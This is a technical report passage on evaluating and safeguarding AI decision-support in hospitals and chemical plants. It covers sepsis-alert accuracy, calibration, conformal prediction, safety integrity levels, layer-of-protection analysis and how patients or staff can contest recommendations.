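The second version performed better than the first in every system. On the same patients, the first version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs of 7% to 14%. At Michigan, the second version caught 60% of cases at a specificity of 83%, compared with 33% for the first version in the 2021 study. This comparison is only approximate because the two studies defined sepsis differently. The PPV hardly changed, partly because only 4.1% of the encounters in the new analysis involved sepsis after exclusions.

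The table also shows why a hospital cannot copy another hospital's threshold. The threshold that gave 60% sensitivity was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

These figures count each hospital encounter once. An encounter is a true positive if any score exceeded the threshold before sepsis began, even days earlier. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and a nurse who sees an alert wants to know whether the patient is about to become septic. When Wong and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, the PPV fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 high scores for each one followed by sepsis in that time. Silencing repeat alerts for several hours reduces their number but does not make the remaining ones more accurate. Reports that give only the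 per-encounter figure make alerts look more precise than staff will find them.

One weakness of this study is that staff could already see the new alerts. As in the San Diego study, an alert that prompts cultures and antibiotics can help a patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change significantly after the switch and all four systems had used the old alert before.

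Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem with a silent trial, in which the model scored patients but staff did not see the results. The trial covered 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in 2024. The AUROC was 0.89, within the range of the four-system study, which suggests that visible alerts do not explain most of the improvement. But no threshold gave a PPV above 50%. At the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases and flagged 21% of all encounters. About one in nine flagged encounters involved sepsis, and the median warning time was 3.4 hours.

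The same trial applied three definitions of sepsis to the same scores to measure how much the choice of definition matters. The definitions were Sepsis-3, which is common in research; SEP-1, which comes from a US measure of hospital quality; and the Adult Sepsis Event, which is used for public-health surveillance.

| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
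| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The model ranked patients best under SEP-1, but its alerts were more often correct under Sepsis-3, because more patients met that definition. A supplier could truthfully advertise 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients. Before seeing the results, a hospital should choose the definition that fits the decision its staff will make.

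Neither of the 2026 studies measured whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations were using it, while more than 100 still used the first version.

### Performance by subgroup

A model can perform well overall but poorly in the group that matters most. In the silent trial, 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission, and sepsis was very rare among them. The model could easily rank these patients below those who were seriously ill, which raised its overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 was only 0.75. Performance also varied by location. When Dutta and colleagues judged each score by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The researchers attribute the lower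 figure in intensive care to patients there being more alike, since many already have abnormal readings, which leaves a model less to distinguish them by.

For a ward alert, the ward figures should count for more than the hospital-wide average. The threshold may also need to differ, since the best-balanced score was 9 for all encounters but 18 for admissions from the emergency department. More than a third of those admissions still scored 18 or higher.

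Differences between demographic groups were smaller. The AUROC was 0.90 for women and 0.88 for men, and 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for White patients. Wong and colleagues also found no major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with each group's sepsis rate. These results are only partly reassuring, because two groups can have the same AUROC but different sensitivities at a shared threshold if one group's scores are generally lower. Results for small groups are also very uncertain. In the silent trial, the category for multiracial and other patients contained only 36 Sepsis-3 cases.

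The sepsis labels can also hide a model's mistakes, because the definition in the four-system study counts only patients who received cultures and antibiotics. If doctors tend to overlook sepsis in one group, the data will record some of those patients as not having had it, and a model that also overlooks them will appear to be correct. Researchers could look for this error by having doctors review a sample of records from untreated patients, though even careful reviewers sometimes disagree about who had sepsis.

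In industry, subgroups are based on the production process. PIC/S suggests in the draft Annex 22 that medicine manufacturers divide the expected inputs by factors such as site, equipment, material and type of defect, and allows them to set different acceptance criteria for each subgroup. For a fault-diagnosis panel, engineers might report results separately for start-up, steady operation and shutdown. A panel that spends 95% of its time in steady operation could be useless during start-up without much effect on its average result.

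### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk of sepsis should develop sepsis. A model can rank patients correctly and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model would leave the order of the patients and the AUROC unchanged, but the stated risks would be too low.

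Some scores can be mistaken for probabilities. Epic's model produces a score from 0 to 100, but Dutta and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. A doctor who reads the score as a percentage risk could badly overestimate the danger.

To check calibration, analysts usually sort patients by predicted risk, divide them into groups and plot the average prediction in each group against the share who developed sepsis. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the plot into one number:

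ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |observed rate in group k − average prediction in group k|

Here nₖ is the number of patients in group k and N is the total. Suppose a model predicts an average sepsis risk of 5% for 900 patients, and 2% of them develop sepsis. It predicts an average risk of 40% for another 100 patients, and 15% develop it. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.25, or about 0.05.

Despite this low ECE, the model overstates the risk by 25 percentage points for the patients who would trigger an alert. In the silent trial, the ECE for Sepsis-3 was also 0.05 when the scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Since only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis, an average error of 5 percentage points is large, and the researchers called the model's calibration relatively poor. Even a very low ECE can mislead, because a model that gave every patient a risk of 2.9% would have an ECE of almost zero in that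 population but would be useless for choosing whom to examine.

A simpler check is to divide the observed number of cases by the expected number. *New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* describes Dutch models for use in general practice. When the researchers tested them on 440 patients at a teaching hospital, the ratios were 1.4 and 1.5, so the hospital had 40% to 50% more sepsis cases than the models predicted. The models still ranked those patients fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.84. Developers can often correct such an error by fitting a new conversion from score to probability on local data, without retraining the whole model.

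ISPE proposed another measure, the Brier score, in its comments on Annex 22. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A patient with a predicted risk of 20% who develops sepsis contributes (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64. Lower scores are better. The score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish patients who will have the event from those who will not, so a change in the score could come from either or both. Rare events also produce low scores automatically. In the silent trial, predicting 2.9% for everyone would give a score of about 0.03.

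Poor calibration can change the advice given by a control-room panel that weighs costs against probabilities. In the earlier example of falling pressure in a methanol tank, the panel gave a 70% probability to a failed controller and recommended the backup nitrogen supply. With the same costs, adjusting the flow by hand becomes the better choice once that probability exceeds about 82%. If controllers are at fault in 85% of the cases where the panel gives a probability of 70%, it will recommend the wrong action even though it has correctly named the most likely fault.

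### Repeatability of output

Consistency is part of reliability because users cannot plan around advice that changes for no clinical or technical reason. Engineers can test the consistency of a conventional model with fixed parameters by rerunning it on stored inputs and checking that the outputs match. Apparent inconsistencies often come from the data. If a laboratory corrects a result after an alert has fired, recalculating from the current record will give a different score, although the model has not changed.

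A language model can answer the same question differently even when the deliberate randomness in its answers is turned off. Small differences in how processors round and combine numbers can lead it to choose a different word, and the later words depend on that choice.

A language model that gives identical answers to identical inputs, as PIC/S asks of models in critical uses, could still change its advice when the input is reworded, for example when a doctor lists the same symptoms in a different order. The order carries no medical information, so if the advice changes, at least one of the two answers is wrong.

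A useful test compares the recommended actions, not the wording, since two differently worded answers may recommend the same treatment. Testers can submit each case several times in identical words, then in several versions that clinicians agree are equivalent, and sort the answers into actions such as "give antibiotics now" and "wait for results". Suppose that in ten runs of one case the model recommends antibiotics seven times and waiting three times. Two doctors who each asked once would have a 58% chance (0.7² + 0.3²) of getting the same advice. Testers should also report how many cases receive more than one recommendation, because an average over many easy cases can hide large variation in the difficult ones.

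ISPE argues that measures such as sensitivity do not apply to generated text, and suggests assessing relevance, coherence and uncertainty as well. But relevance and coherence are weak evidence of safety, because a suggestion to heat a reactor to the wrong temperature can be both relevant and coherent. If each answer leads to one of a limited number of actions, testers can sort the answers by action and calculate ordinary error rates.

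A language model can also introduce variation into a system that otherwise appears stable. Dutta and colleagues mention newer sepsis models that use language models to extract information, such as signs of confusion, from clinical notes. If the extraction step records confusion on one run and misses it on the next, even a fully deterministic risk model will produce two different scores for the same note. Testers therefore have to rerun the whole chain from the original text.

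### Withholding a recommendation

Abstention means withholding a recommendation when the system's confidence is too low or the input is unfamiliar. The designer sets a minimum confidence, which involves a trade-off between coverage (the share of cases that receive advice) and the error rate among those cases. The following invented figures illustrate this trade-off for a fault-diagnosis panel tested on 200 simulated faults.

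| Minimum confidence | Cases with advice | Coverage | Wrong diagnoses | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 100% | 30 | 15% |
| 70% | 150 | 75% | 12 | 8% |
| 90% | 80 | 40% | 2 | 2.5% |

Raising the minimum to 90% prevents 28 of the 30 wrong diagnoses but leaves the operator to handle 120 faults without help, and those are likely to be the harder ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how well operators diagnose them alone, so a lower error rate for the panel does not prove that the plant is safer.

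Clause 9 of the draft Annex 22 applies this idea to medicines manufacturing. During testing, the system should, where applicable, log the model's confidence for each prediction or classification. The model should have a confidence threshold so that it gives results only when suitable. If confidence is very low, PIC/S asks manufacturers to consider having the model mark the outcome "undecided". A camera system that inspects vials could accept vials that are clearly sound, reject those with obvious defects and send uncertain cases to a trained inspector.

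The clause lets the manufacturer choose the confidence threshold and does not require the confidence scores to be calibrated. A manufacturer that set a minimum of 95% without checking calibration would not know whether the accepted results were wrong 5% or 20% of the time. Testers can check calibration by comparing the logged scores with the correct answers.

Low confidence also does not identify every case that a model cannot handle. *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, published in Pharmaceutical Online, describes a tool that graded the seriousness of manufacturing deviations. The client had trained it on data from a sterile manufacturing site and then also used it at a packaging site. The tool relied on words such as "sterile", and when they were missing it graded deviations low or medium, including some that should have been high risk. Reviewers found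 each grade plausible, and the pattern emerged only when someone compared several months of results by site. This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but it is easy to see how a model trained on the sterile site's data could treat the absence of such words as a sign of low risk.

Systems therefore need a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. The simplest is a list of permitted sites, patient groups or operating modes, which would have stopped the tool at the packaging plant. Another rejects readings outside the range in the training data. Neither check catches an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose two reactor temperatures normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9, but one is now two standard deviations above its average and the other is two below. Neither reading is remarkable alone. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from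 the average while accounting for such correlations, is about 9 in this case. It would be about 2 if both temperatures were high by the same amount. The opposite readings might come from a sensor failure or a fault that the model has never seen, and in either case the panel should not offer a routine diagnosis.

A model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and still make errors on familiar ones, so this check also needs a threshold and produces false alarms. Abstention can also exclude a large share of the cases that matter. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the second version's scores in a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. In the four-system study, between 10% and 30% of sepsis encounters met the definition during that period, and Wong and colleagues excluded them. If Michigan counted its excluded patients as missed, sensitivity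 would fall from 60% to about 42%. Many of these patients may have needed no alert, since staff had probably already begun to investigate an infection, but a hospital that sees only the 60% figure will overestimate how many sepsis cases the model detects.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for setting such thresholds so that the error rate has a known limit. It produces a set of answers, rather than a single answer, that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It works with almost any model, even a poorly calibrated one, but a poor model will produce large and unhelpful sets. The sepsis alert COMPOSER is partly named after this method.

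Suppose engineers want the control-room panel's set of possible faults to omit the true fault at most 10% of the time. They have 99 past faults with confirmed causes that they did not use to train the model.

1. For each of the 99 cases, they run the model and note the probability it gave to the true fault.
2. They subtract that probability from 1. The result is a nonconformity score, which is high when the model considered the truth unlikely. If the model gave the true fault 80%, the score is 0.2.
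3. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. They calculate which score to use as the threshold: (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.75.
5. For a new case, the panel lists every fault whose score would be 0.75 or less, which means every fault with a probability of at least 25%.

In the methanol tank example, the model gave 70% to the controller and 30% to the nitrogen supply, so the panel would list both. If it had given them 92% and 8%, the panel would list only the controller. Engineers could have the panel name a fault only if the set contains exactly one, and show "undecided" otherwise. The set can also be empty, for example if five faults each have a probability of 20%.

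The guarantee holds because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The panel's set includes the true fault if the score is among the lowest 90, which has a probability of 90 in 100. Statisticians call the required condition exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change their statistical properties. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

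The 90% is an average over many possible sets of calibration cases. With only 99 cases, an unlucky selection can give a threshold that is too low, and the long-run coverage for a particular panel would usually lie between about 84% and 95%. Stricter targets also need more data. For an error limit of 1%, the engineers would have to use the 99th smallest score, which is their largest, and for 0.1% they would need at least 999 confirmed faults.

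The guarantee also applies only to the average error rate across all sets, including the long ones. In 100 cases, for example, the panel might list several faults 60 times, always including the true one, and name a single fault 40 times, 10 of them wrongly. The overall error rate would be 10%, as guaranteed, but a quarter of the definite diagnoses would be wrong. Engineers who show operators only the definite diagnoses need to measure that error rate separately.

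This problem is more serious for rare conditions. If 7% of patients have sepsis, an alert that put only "no sepsis" in the set for all of 1,000 patients would be right for 930 of them. It would meet a 10% error limit but miss all 70 septic patients. Developers can prevent this by calibrating on septic patients separately, so that the limit applies to them as a group. They would need about 1,400 patients to find 99 with sepsis.

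All of this depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases, and in a plant they can stop doing so overnight. Suppose engineers replace the catalyst, and the temperature patterns that accompany each fault shift. The model now tends to give the true fault a lower probability. Before the change, about 90% of nonconformity scores were at or below 0.75, but now only 70% are. The panel still uses the old threshold, so its sets omit the true fault 30% of the time instead of 10%. The rank argument no longer holds, because the new scores tend to fall near the top of the order. The screen may show no sign of the problem. If the model is confidently wrong, the panel may even name a single fault more often, which an operator could easily take as a sign that the panel is working well.

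Recalibrating on cases from after the change would restore the guarantee, but a plant may need years to accumulate 99 confirmed faults. Ninety-nine readings from a single incident cannot replace them, because the readings are closely related and engineers can learn little from them about the next incident. Simulated faults are quicker to produce, but then the guarantee applies to the simulator. It applies to the plant only as far as real faults produce the same pattern of scores, and engineers need real faults to check that. Until they have enough, the panel's 90% is an assumption about the new catalyst, and it is safer to withhold definite diagnoses for the faults the catalyst affects.

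## Independent safeguards around the recommendation

No test can show that a model will never be wrong, and a change of catalyst can suddenly make a reliable panel unreliable. Engineers therefore try to ensure that a wrong recommendation cannot by itself cause serious harm. They can limit what the system may suggest, check suggestions against fixed rules, keep a way of working without the AI, and install a separate protection system that acts regardless of what the AI recommends. These safeguards can also catch some mistakes people make without any advice.

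### Limits, monitors and fallback

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and safety also called TR 5469, describes several ways to build a safe system around a model that makes mistakes. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published it in January 2024, and India adopted the same text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

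The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit. If a reactor normally runs between 70 and 85°C, software can block any suggested setting outside that range. It is better for the controller to refuse such a setting whoever enters it, because the limit then catches typing errors too. A narrower range blocks more errors but also more useful advice. According to TR 5469, a simple limit can restrict an AI so much that its behaviour just mimics the limiter, and the plant gains nothing from using the AI.

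A limit on the setting may not be enough if the process responds slowly. A reactor can be at a safe temperature but heating too fast to stop in time. Control engineers deal with this by using a barrier function, which restricts how quickly the process may approach a dangerous state. A simple version for temperature is:

dT/dt ≤ α × (Tₘₐₓ − T)

Here T is the temperature, dT/dt is its rate of increase, Tₘₐₓ is the highest safe temperature, and α determines how cautiously the reactor must approach it. If Tₘₐₓ is 100°C and α is 0.1 per minute, the reactor may heat by 2°C a minute at 80°C, by 0.5°C a minute at 95°C and not at all at 100°C. The rule works only if the cooling system is strong enough to keep heating within those limits. Software that applies the rule to recommendations must also predict how fast the reactor would heat if each one were followed, and that prediction could be wrong.

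A monitor can switch to a fallback when the model's inputs are unfamiliar or its outputs look unsafe. The fallback might be a conventional controller or shutting equipment down. The monitor has to switch while the plant can still reach a safe state. If emergency cooling takes five minutes to work and the temperature is rising by 2°C a minute, a monitor that waits until 95°C will let the reactor reach 105°C.

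Engineers can also have several models vote. If three models are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But if all three learned from data collected before the catalyst changed, they may make the same mistakes, and voting will hardly help. TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity, for example in development teams, training data and sensors. The formaldehyde panel checks its controller values against a second model, but both models depend on readings from the same plant, so one faulty sensor could cause errors in both.

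### Dose limits in hospitals

Hospitals use similar limits for medicines. Prescribing software can compare each order with a maximum dose, and many infusion pumps contain a drug library with limits for each medicine. A soft limit produces a warning that the nurse can override, while a hard limit prevents the infusion from starting until the nurse changes the dose.

COMPOSER does not recommend doses, but a hospital could add software that does. Suppose the software suggests gentamicin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys, which remove it from the body. The intended dose is 7 mg per kilogram of body weight, or 490 mg for a 70 kg patient. The prescribing system has hard limits, invented for this example, of 8 mg per kilogram and 700 mg in total.

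| Case | Suggested dose | Limit per kilogram | Limit on total dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model suggests 15 mg/kg for a 70 kg patient | 1,050 mg | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Model suggests 15 mg/kg for a 40 kg patient | 600 mg | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Someone enters the 70 kg patient's weight as 154, the figure in pounds | 1,078 mg | Allows it | Blocks it |
| The 70 kg patient has failing kidneys | 490 mg | Allows it | Allows it |

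If a patient's recorded weight is wrong, a dose limit per kilogram may miss the error because the check uses the same wrong number as the model. A limit on the total dose can catch it because that limit does not depend on weight. Neither limit protects a patient with failing kidneys. A further rule could compare the order with the latest kidney test, if the record contains a recent one.

Hard limits can delay treatment for the rare patient who needs an unusual dose, so hospitals often prefer soft limits where practice varies. But staff who see many unnecessary warnings may start to override them by habit. On many pumps, a nurse can also bypass both kinds of limit by running an infusion without selecting a drug from the library.

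### Functional safety and integrity levels

Plants take this approach further by installing protection systems that act without human intervention. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on these systems and other risk-reduction measures working correctly. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, and IEC 61511 applies the same ideas to the process industries.

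A typical safety function in a chemical plant has a temperature sensor, a logic unit and a valve that cuts off the feed if the reactor gets too hot. Each occasion on which it needs to act is a demand. The standards define four safety integrity levels (SILs) by how often the function may fail:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for frequent or continuous demand |
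|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities in the middle column apply if demands occur no more than once a year. The level describes the whole function, so a reliable logic unit can't compensate for a weaker sensor or valve. If the sensor fails on 0.5% of demands, the logic unit on 0.05% and the valve on 1%, the function fails on about 1.55% and reaches only SIL 1.

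An AI model needs more than a low failure probability to qualify for a SIL. A panel that detects 95% of faults has a failure probability of 0.05, which lies in the SIL 1 band, but the standards also require methods to prevent systematic failures. These failures come from mistakes in design and recur whenever the same conditions do. A trained model's errors are mostly of this kind. A panel that misreads a fault after a catalyst change may misread it every time, so the 5% miss rate from earlier tests is a poor guide to how it will perform on the next demand.

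Standard methods for preventing systematic failures in software require engineers to analyse how the software works. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, points out that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle "black box" software, and that statistical evaluation of safety software remains controversial. Statistical evaluation also requires a lot of data. To show with 95% confidence that a function fails on fewer than 1 in 10 demands, engineers need 29 independent, realistic demands without a failure, and for 1 in 100 they need 299. A plant with one demand every ten years would have to rely on simulations.

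### A layer-of-protection calculation

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how often a dangerous event will get past all of a plant's safeguards. Analysts multiply the event's yearly frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure.

Suppose the reactor's cooling fails 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average. An alarm sounds, but the operator's response fails 1 time in 10. A relief device should then release the pressure, but it fails 1 time in 100. The remaining frequency is:

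0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one accident in 10,000 years on average. If the company's target is 0.00001 accidents a year, it needs another layer that fails at most 1 time in 10. It could install an automatic shutdown function that meets SIL 1. It might prefer to count an AI panel it already owns as that layer, arguing that the panel also warns of cooling failures and is right at least nine times in ten.

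The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Each layer must also be able to prevent the accident on its own, and engineers must be able to test it. The panel uses the same temperature sensor as the alarm and relies on the same operator. Suppose that in 100 cooling failures, the alarm response would fail twice because the sensor reads too low, and eight times because the operator is busy, misjudges the problem or acts too late. The table shows how much the panel might help under different assumptions.

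| Assumption about the panel | Failures of alarm and panel together, per 100 | Accidents per year |
|---|---|---|
| No panel | 10 | 0.0001 |
| Independent of the alarm, and fails 1 time in 10 | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Corrects two of the eight operator failures | 8 | 0.00008 |
| Corrects all eight operator failures | 2 | 0.00002 |
| Corrects none, and misleads the operator in five other cases | 15 | 0.00015 |

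Even if the panel corrected every operator failure, the shared sensor would keep the risk at twice the target. If it corrected two of the eight operator failures, it would reduce the risk by a factor of 1.25 instead of the 10 the company claimed. The last row is also realistic, because a confident but wrong diagnosis can distract an operator from an alarm that would otherwise have been enough. The panel therefore gets no credit as a separate layer.

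The advice could still improve the alarm layer. An operator who gets a forecast several minutes before the alarm, as at Port Arthur, may well fail less often. Analysts would have to show that the operator's failure rate had fallen, and they rarely credit a person's alarm response with a failure rate better than 1 in 10 anyway. It is safer to treat the improvement as a margin that the plant does not depend on. To count as a layer of its own, the advice would need at least its own sensor, a different person to act on it, and good evidence of how often the whole arrangement fails.

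The panel can also affect parts of the calculation that do not include it. An optimiser that keeps the reactor closer to its temperature limit could double the number of dangerous upsets, which would double the number of accidents. It could also suggest a more concentrated feed that releases more heat than the relief device can handle, so the device would open as intended and still fail to protect the reactor. Output limits therefore have to keep the process within the conditions the protection was designed for, and the plant should count how often its protection acts. Two shutdowns in a year would suggest that the assumed rate of 0.1 upsets a year is too low.

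### How ISO/IEC classifies AI in safety functions

The law's definition of a safety component does not tell engineers how much evidence a particular model needs. TR 5469 offers an example of a scheme for this, which combines how a system uses AI with how well existing safety methods can deal with the technology. It divides uses into these levels:

| Usage level | How the system uses AI | Example |
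|---|---|---|
| A1 | Within a safety system, where AI can make automated decisions | A model that closes the feed valve |
| A2 | Within a safety system, without automated decisions by AI | A model that diagnoses faults in the shutdown system |
| B1 and B2 | Only during development of a safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make automated decisions, B2 if not | A tool that helps engineers design the shutdown logic |
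| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A panel whose advice changes how often the shutdown system has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with enough separation to have no effect on it | An energy report on an isolated network |

The technology falls into one of three classes. In Class I, developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. In Class II, those standards are not enough, but developers can identify additional methods that reduce risk enough. In Class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain technology from more than one class. The software libraries that run a neural network may be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

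For Class III technology, TR 5469 identifies no adequate set of methods at any level from A1 to C. It also restricts AI at those levels to learning during development, so a model can keep learning in use only at level D.

The control-room panel normally belongs at level C, which covers AI that reduces risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. If the company gave the panel credit in its layer-of-protection analysis, the panel's failure would become critical and level C would no longer apply. The company would then have to treat the panel as part of a safety function and produce much stronger evidence, which is a good reason to leave advice out of the analysis.

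TR 5469 contains no requirements that a company could formally comply with. It describes AI as an algorithm that queries a model and produces an output such as a prediction. Ladkin also argues that this description does not fit adaptive control, where a neural network sends commands to the equipment and may keep learning as it does so. This objection matters less for a panel that only makes suggestions, but it would matter more if a supplier let the panel carry out part of the recovery itself.

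IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, similarly concludes that the methods used to build AI differ greatly from those in the wider set of conventional safety standards. Developers will therefore need alternative arguments to show that AI is safe.

The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is in development. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing the series, according to *New Work Item Proposal* from the British standards body BSI. *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. Part 2 gives guidance, and Part 3 contains examples. The project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* shows that voting on the committee draft of Part 3 closed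 on 11 April 2026. National bodies can still ask for substantial changes at that stage, so a plant should not base a purchase contract on the draft text.

One open issue is how strictly to treat AI that reduces risk by less than SIL 1 requires, as an advice panel might. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a mailing-list post, Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a sensor manufacturer, reports that some people would prefer light regulation for such AI, but he thinks it is still worth asking developers for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. That seems reasonable, since a panel can mislead an operator even if it is not credited with reducing risk.

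### Failsafe mechanisms and language models in plants

The 2025 guidance on operational technology from CISA and its partner agencies asks plant owners to make sure an AI system can fail without disrupting critical operations. Owners should be able to return the plant to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so, such as a minimum level of performance or safety for the AI's outputs. Their existing safety and incident procedures should be updated to cover the AI's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies also recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses.

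The guidance gives no numerical thresholds, so each plant has to choose its own. A plant might turn off the panel's advice if two reactor thermometers differ by more than 3°C. The screen should then show clearly that the panel is off, since an operator could mistake a blank panel for a healthy reactor. Because operators can lose the skill of running the reactor by hand, they need regular practice without the panel, which would also test the fallback. Hospitals need the same preparation for times when a sepsis alert is down.

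CISA advises against using language models for safety decisions because they tend to fabricate plausible but false answers, and because it doubts that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions independently. The guidance does not define exactly what counts as making a safety decision. A model that opens a relief valve clearly makes one, but the case is less clear when a model drafts a recovery plan for an operator. The operator formally makes the decision, but if there are only two minutes to act, the draft may in effect determine what happens. The guidance lists false information given to decision-makers as a cause of unsafe conditions, which suggests that plant owners should apply its warning to urgent advice as well.

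Checking a language model's plan with fixed rules or a simulator protects only against errors that those checks can detect. For example, a validator could reject a plan that opens two incompatible valves, but still approve a plan that would be safe for a failed controller when the nitrogen supply has actually failed.

### What the safeguards miss

Advice can be wrong and still stay within every limit, as with the gentamicin dose for the patient with failing kidneys. A series of suggestions can also cause harm that no single one would. For example, a limit of 2°C per change will allow ten separate suggestions from the panel to raise the temperature by 1°C. Engineers can also limit the total change, but only if they foresee the problem. Tighter limits are not a general solution, because the right action for one fault may be the wrong action for another.

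Protection systems also act only on the dangers they were designed for. A high-temperature shutdown will not stop a panel from recommending settings that slowly corrode a pipe or spoil a product. In a hospital, a dose limit will not stop a false sepsis alert from leading to a normal dose of an antibiotic the patient does not need.

Output limits and rule-based checks have nothing to examine when the model fails to produce a warning. A regular signal can confirm that the software is running, but not that it has detected the fault. In a plant, an independent shutdown system can cover some of these failures because it responds to temperature or pressure even if the model gives no warning.

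Sepsis care has no equivalent of a relief valve. The nearest substitute is a simple rule-based alert, like the one Arabi and colleagues tested. It can catch some patients the model misses, but it also produces false alarms and still needs someone to respond. If it reads the same electronic record as the model, neither will detect a deterioration that nobody has recorded. Hospitals therefore need staff to measure vital signs on schedule and call for help when a patient looks ill, even if no alert has appeared.

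## Contestability: who can challenge a recommendation and how

Output limits and shutdown systems miss many wrong recommendations, so people have to catch them. Nurses and operators can reject a recommendation on the spot, but rejecting it doesn't mean anyone will reconsider it. A patient may not know that the AI made a recommendation.

### The steps of a challenge

A full challenge has six parts, and a person can get stuck at any of them.

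| Step | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Notice | The person knows that AI contributed to the decision |
| Grounds | They have enough information to say why it may be wrong |
| Route | They know where to take the objection, and can do so in time |
| Reviewer | Someone with the knowledge and authority to change the outcome considers it |
| Remedy | A justified objection changes the decision, the system or both |
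| Record | Others can later see the objection and the response |

Suppose a patient receives antibiotics after a sepsis alert, turns out not to have had sepsis, and develops a *C. difficile* infection. She probably won't learn about the alert, because the doctor may say only that the team suspected sepsis. If she does find out, she can go to the hospital's complaints office, but its staff are used to judging the conduct of doctors and nurses. They may conclude, perhaps correctly, that the doctor acted reasonably in treating suspected sepsis, which would leave the alert's threshold unchanged. By then, the hospital can treat the infection and perhaps compensate her, but it can't undo the decision to give her antibiotics.

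A nurse using COMPOSER sees the alert and the inputs that contributed most to the score. She can immediately reject the alert for that patient by choosing "no infection suspected". That doesn't solve the problem if she thinks the alert is wrong for a whole group, such as patients recovering from surgery, whose heart rates are often high for other reasons. She can't change the threshold, and unless the hospital has arranged it, her reply won't reach anyone who can. She also has no alert to reject when COMPOSER misses a septic patient, so she needs a separate way to report missed cases.

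The operator in the control room can refuse a suggestion with immediate effect, but may struggle to find someone to review it. If a forecast comes 12 minutes before the alarm at three in the morning, the process engineer who could judge it may be asleep. Fear of blame can also stop an operator who has good grounds for refusing. If he refuses the advice and the reactor shuts down, his managers will ask why he ignored the panel, but if he follows bad advice, he can at least say that the system recommended it.

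### What a patient would need to know

Ploug and Holm (2020), in *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics*, argue that patients should have a right to contest AI diagnoses. In their view, the freedom to disagree is of little use without the information to support an objection. They therefore argue that patients are owed more than a statement that a machine made the diagnosis from health data, but less than a scientific account of why the diagnosis is the best possible one.

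They identify four aspects of a diagnosis that a patient might contest and thirteen pieces of information needed to do so. The examples in the last column apply their list to a sepsis alert.

| Aspect | Information needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use of data | Types of data; their sources | Vital signs from the hospital record, including a reading that belonged to another patient |
| Bias | Training data; who labelled it; tests for bias | Whether the developer tested the alert on patients of her age and ethnic group |
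| Performance | Accuracy; how it was measured; key inputs; alternative diagnoses; what would lead to reconsideration | About one alert in five is correct; her high heart rate raised the score; dehydration could also explain it |
| Division of diagnostic labour | Role of the AI; role of staff; who is responsible | The alert prompted a check, and a named doctor ordered the antibiotics |

Staff would always have to tell patients when they had used AI advice, which deals with the step where the patient in the example got stuck. Developers and hospitals would have to be able to supply the rest of this information to patients who ask for it, and hospitals would have to train staff to explain it. Ploug and Holm expect most people to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation.

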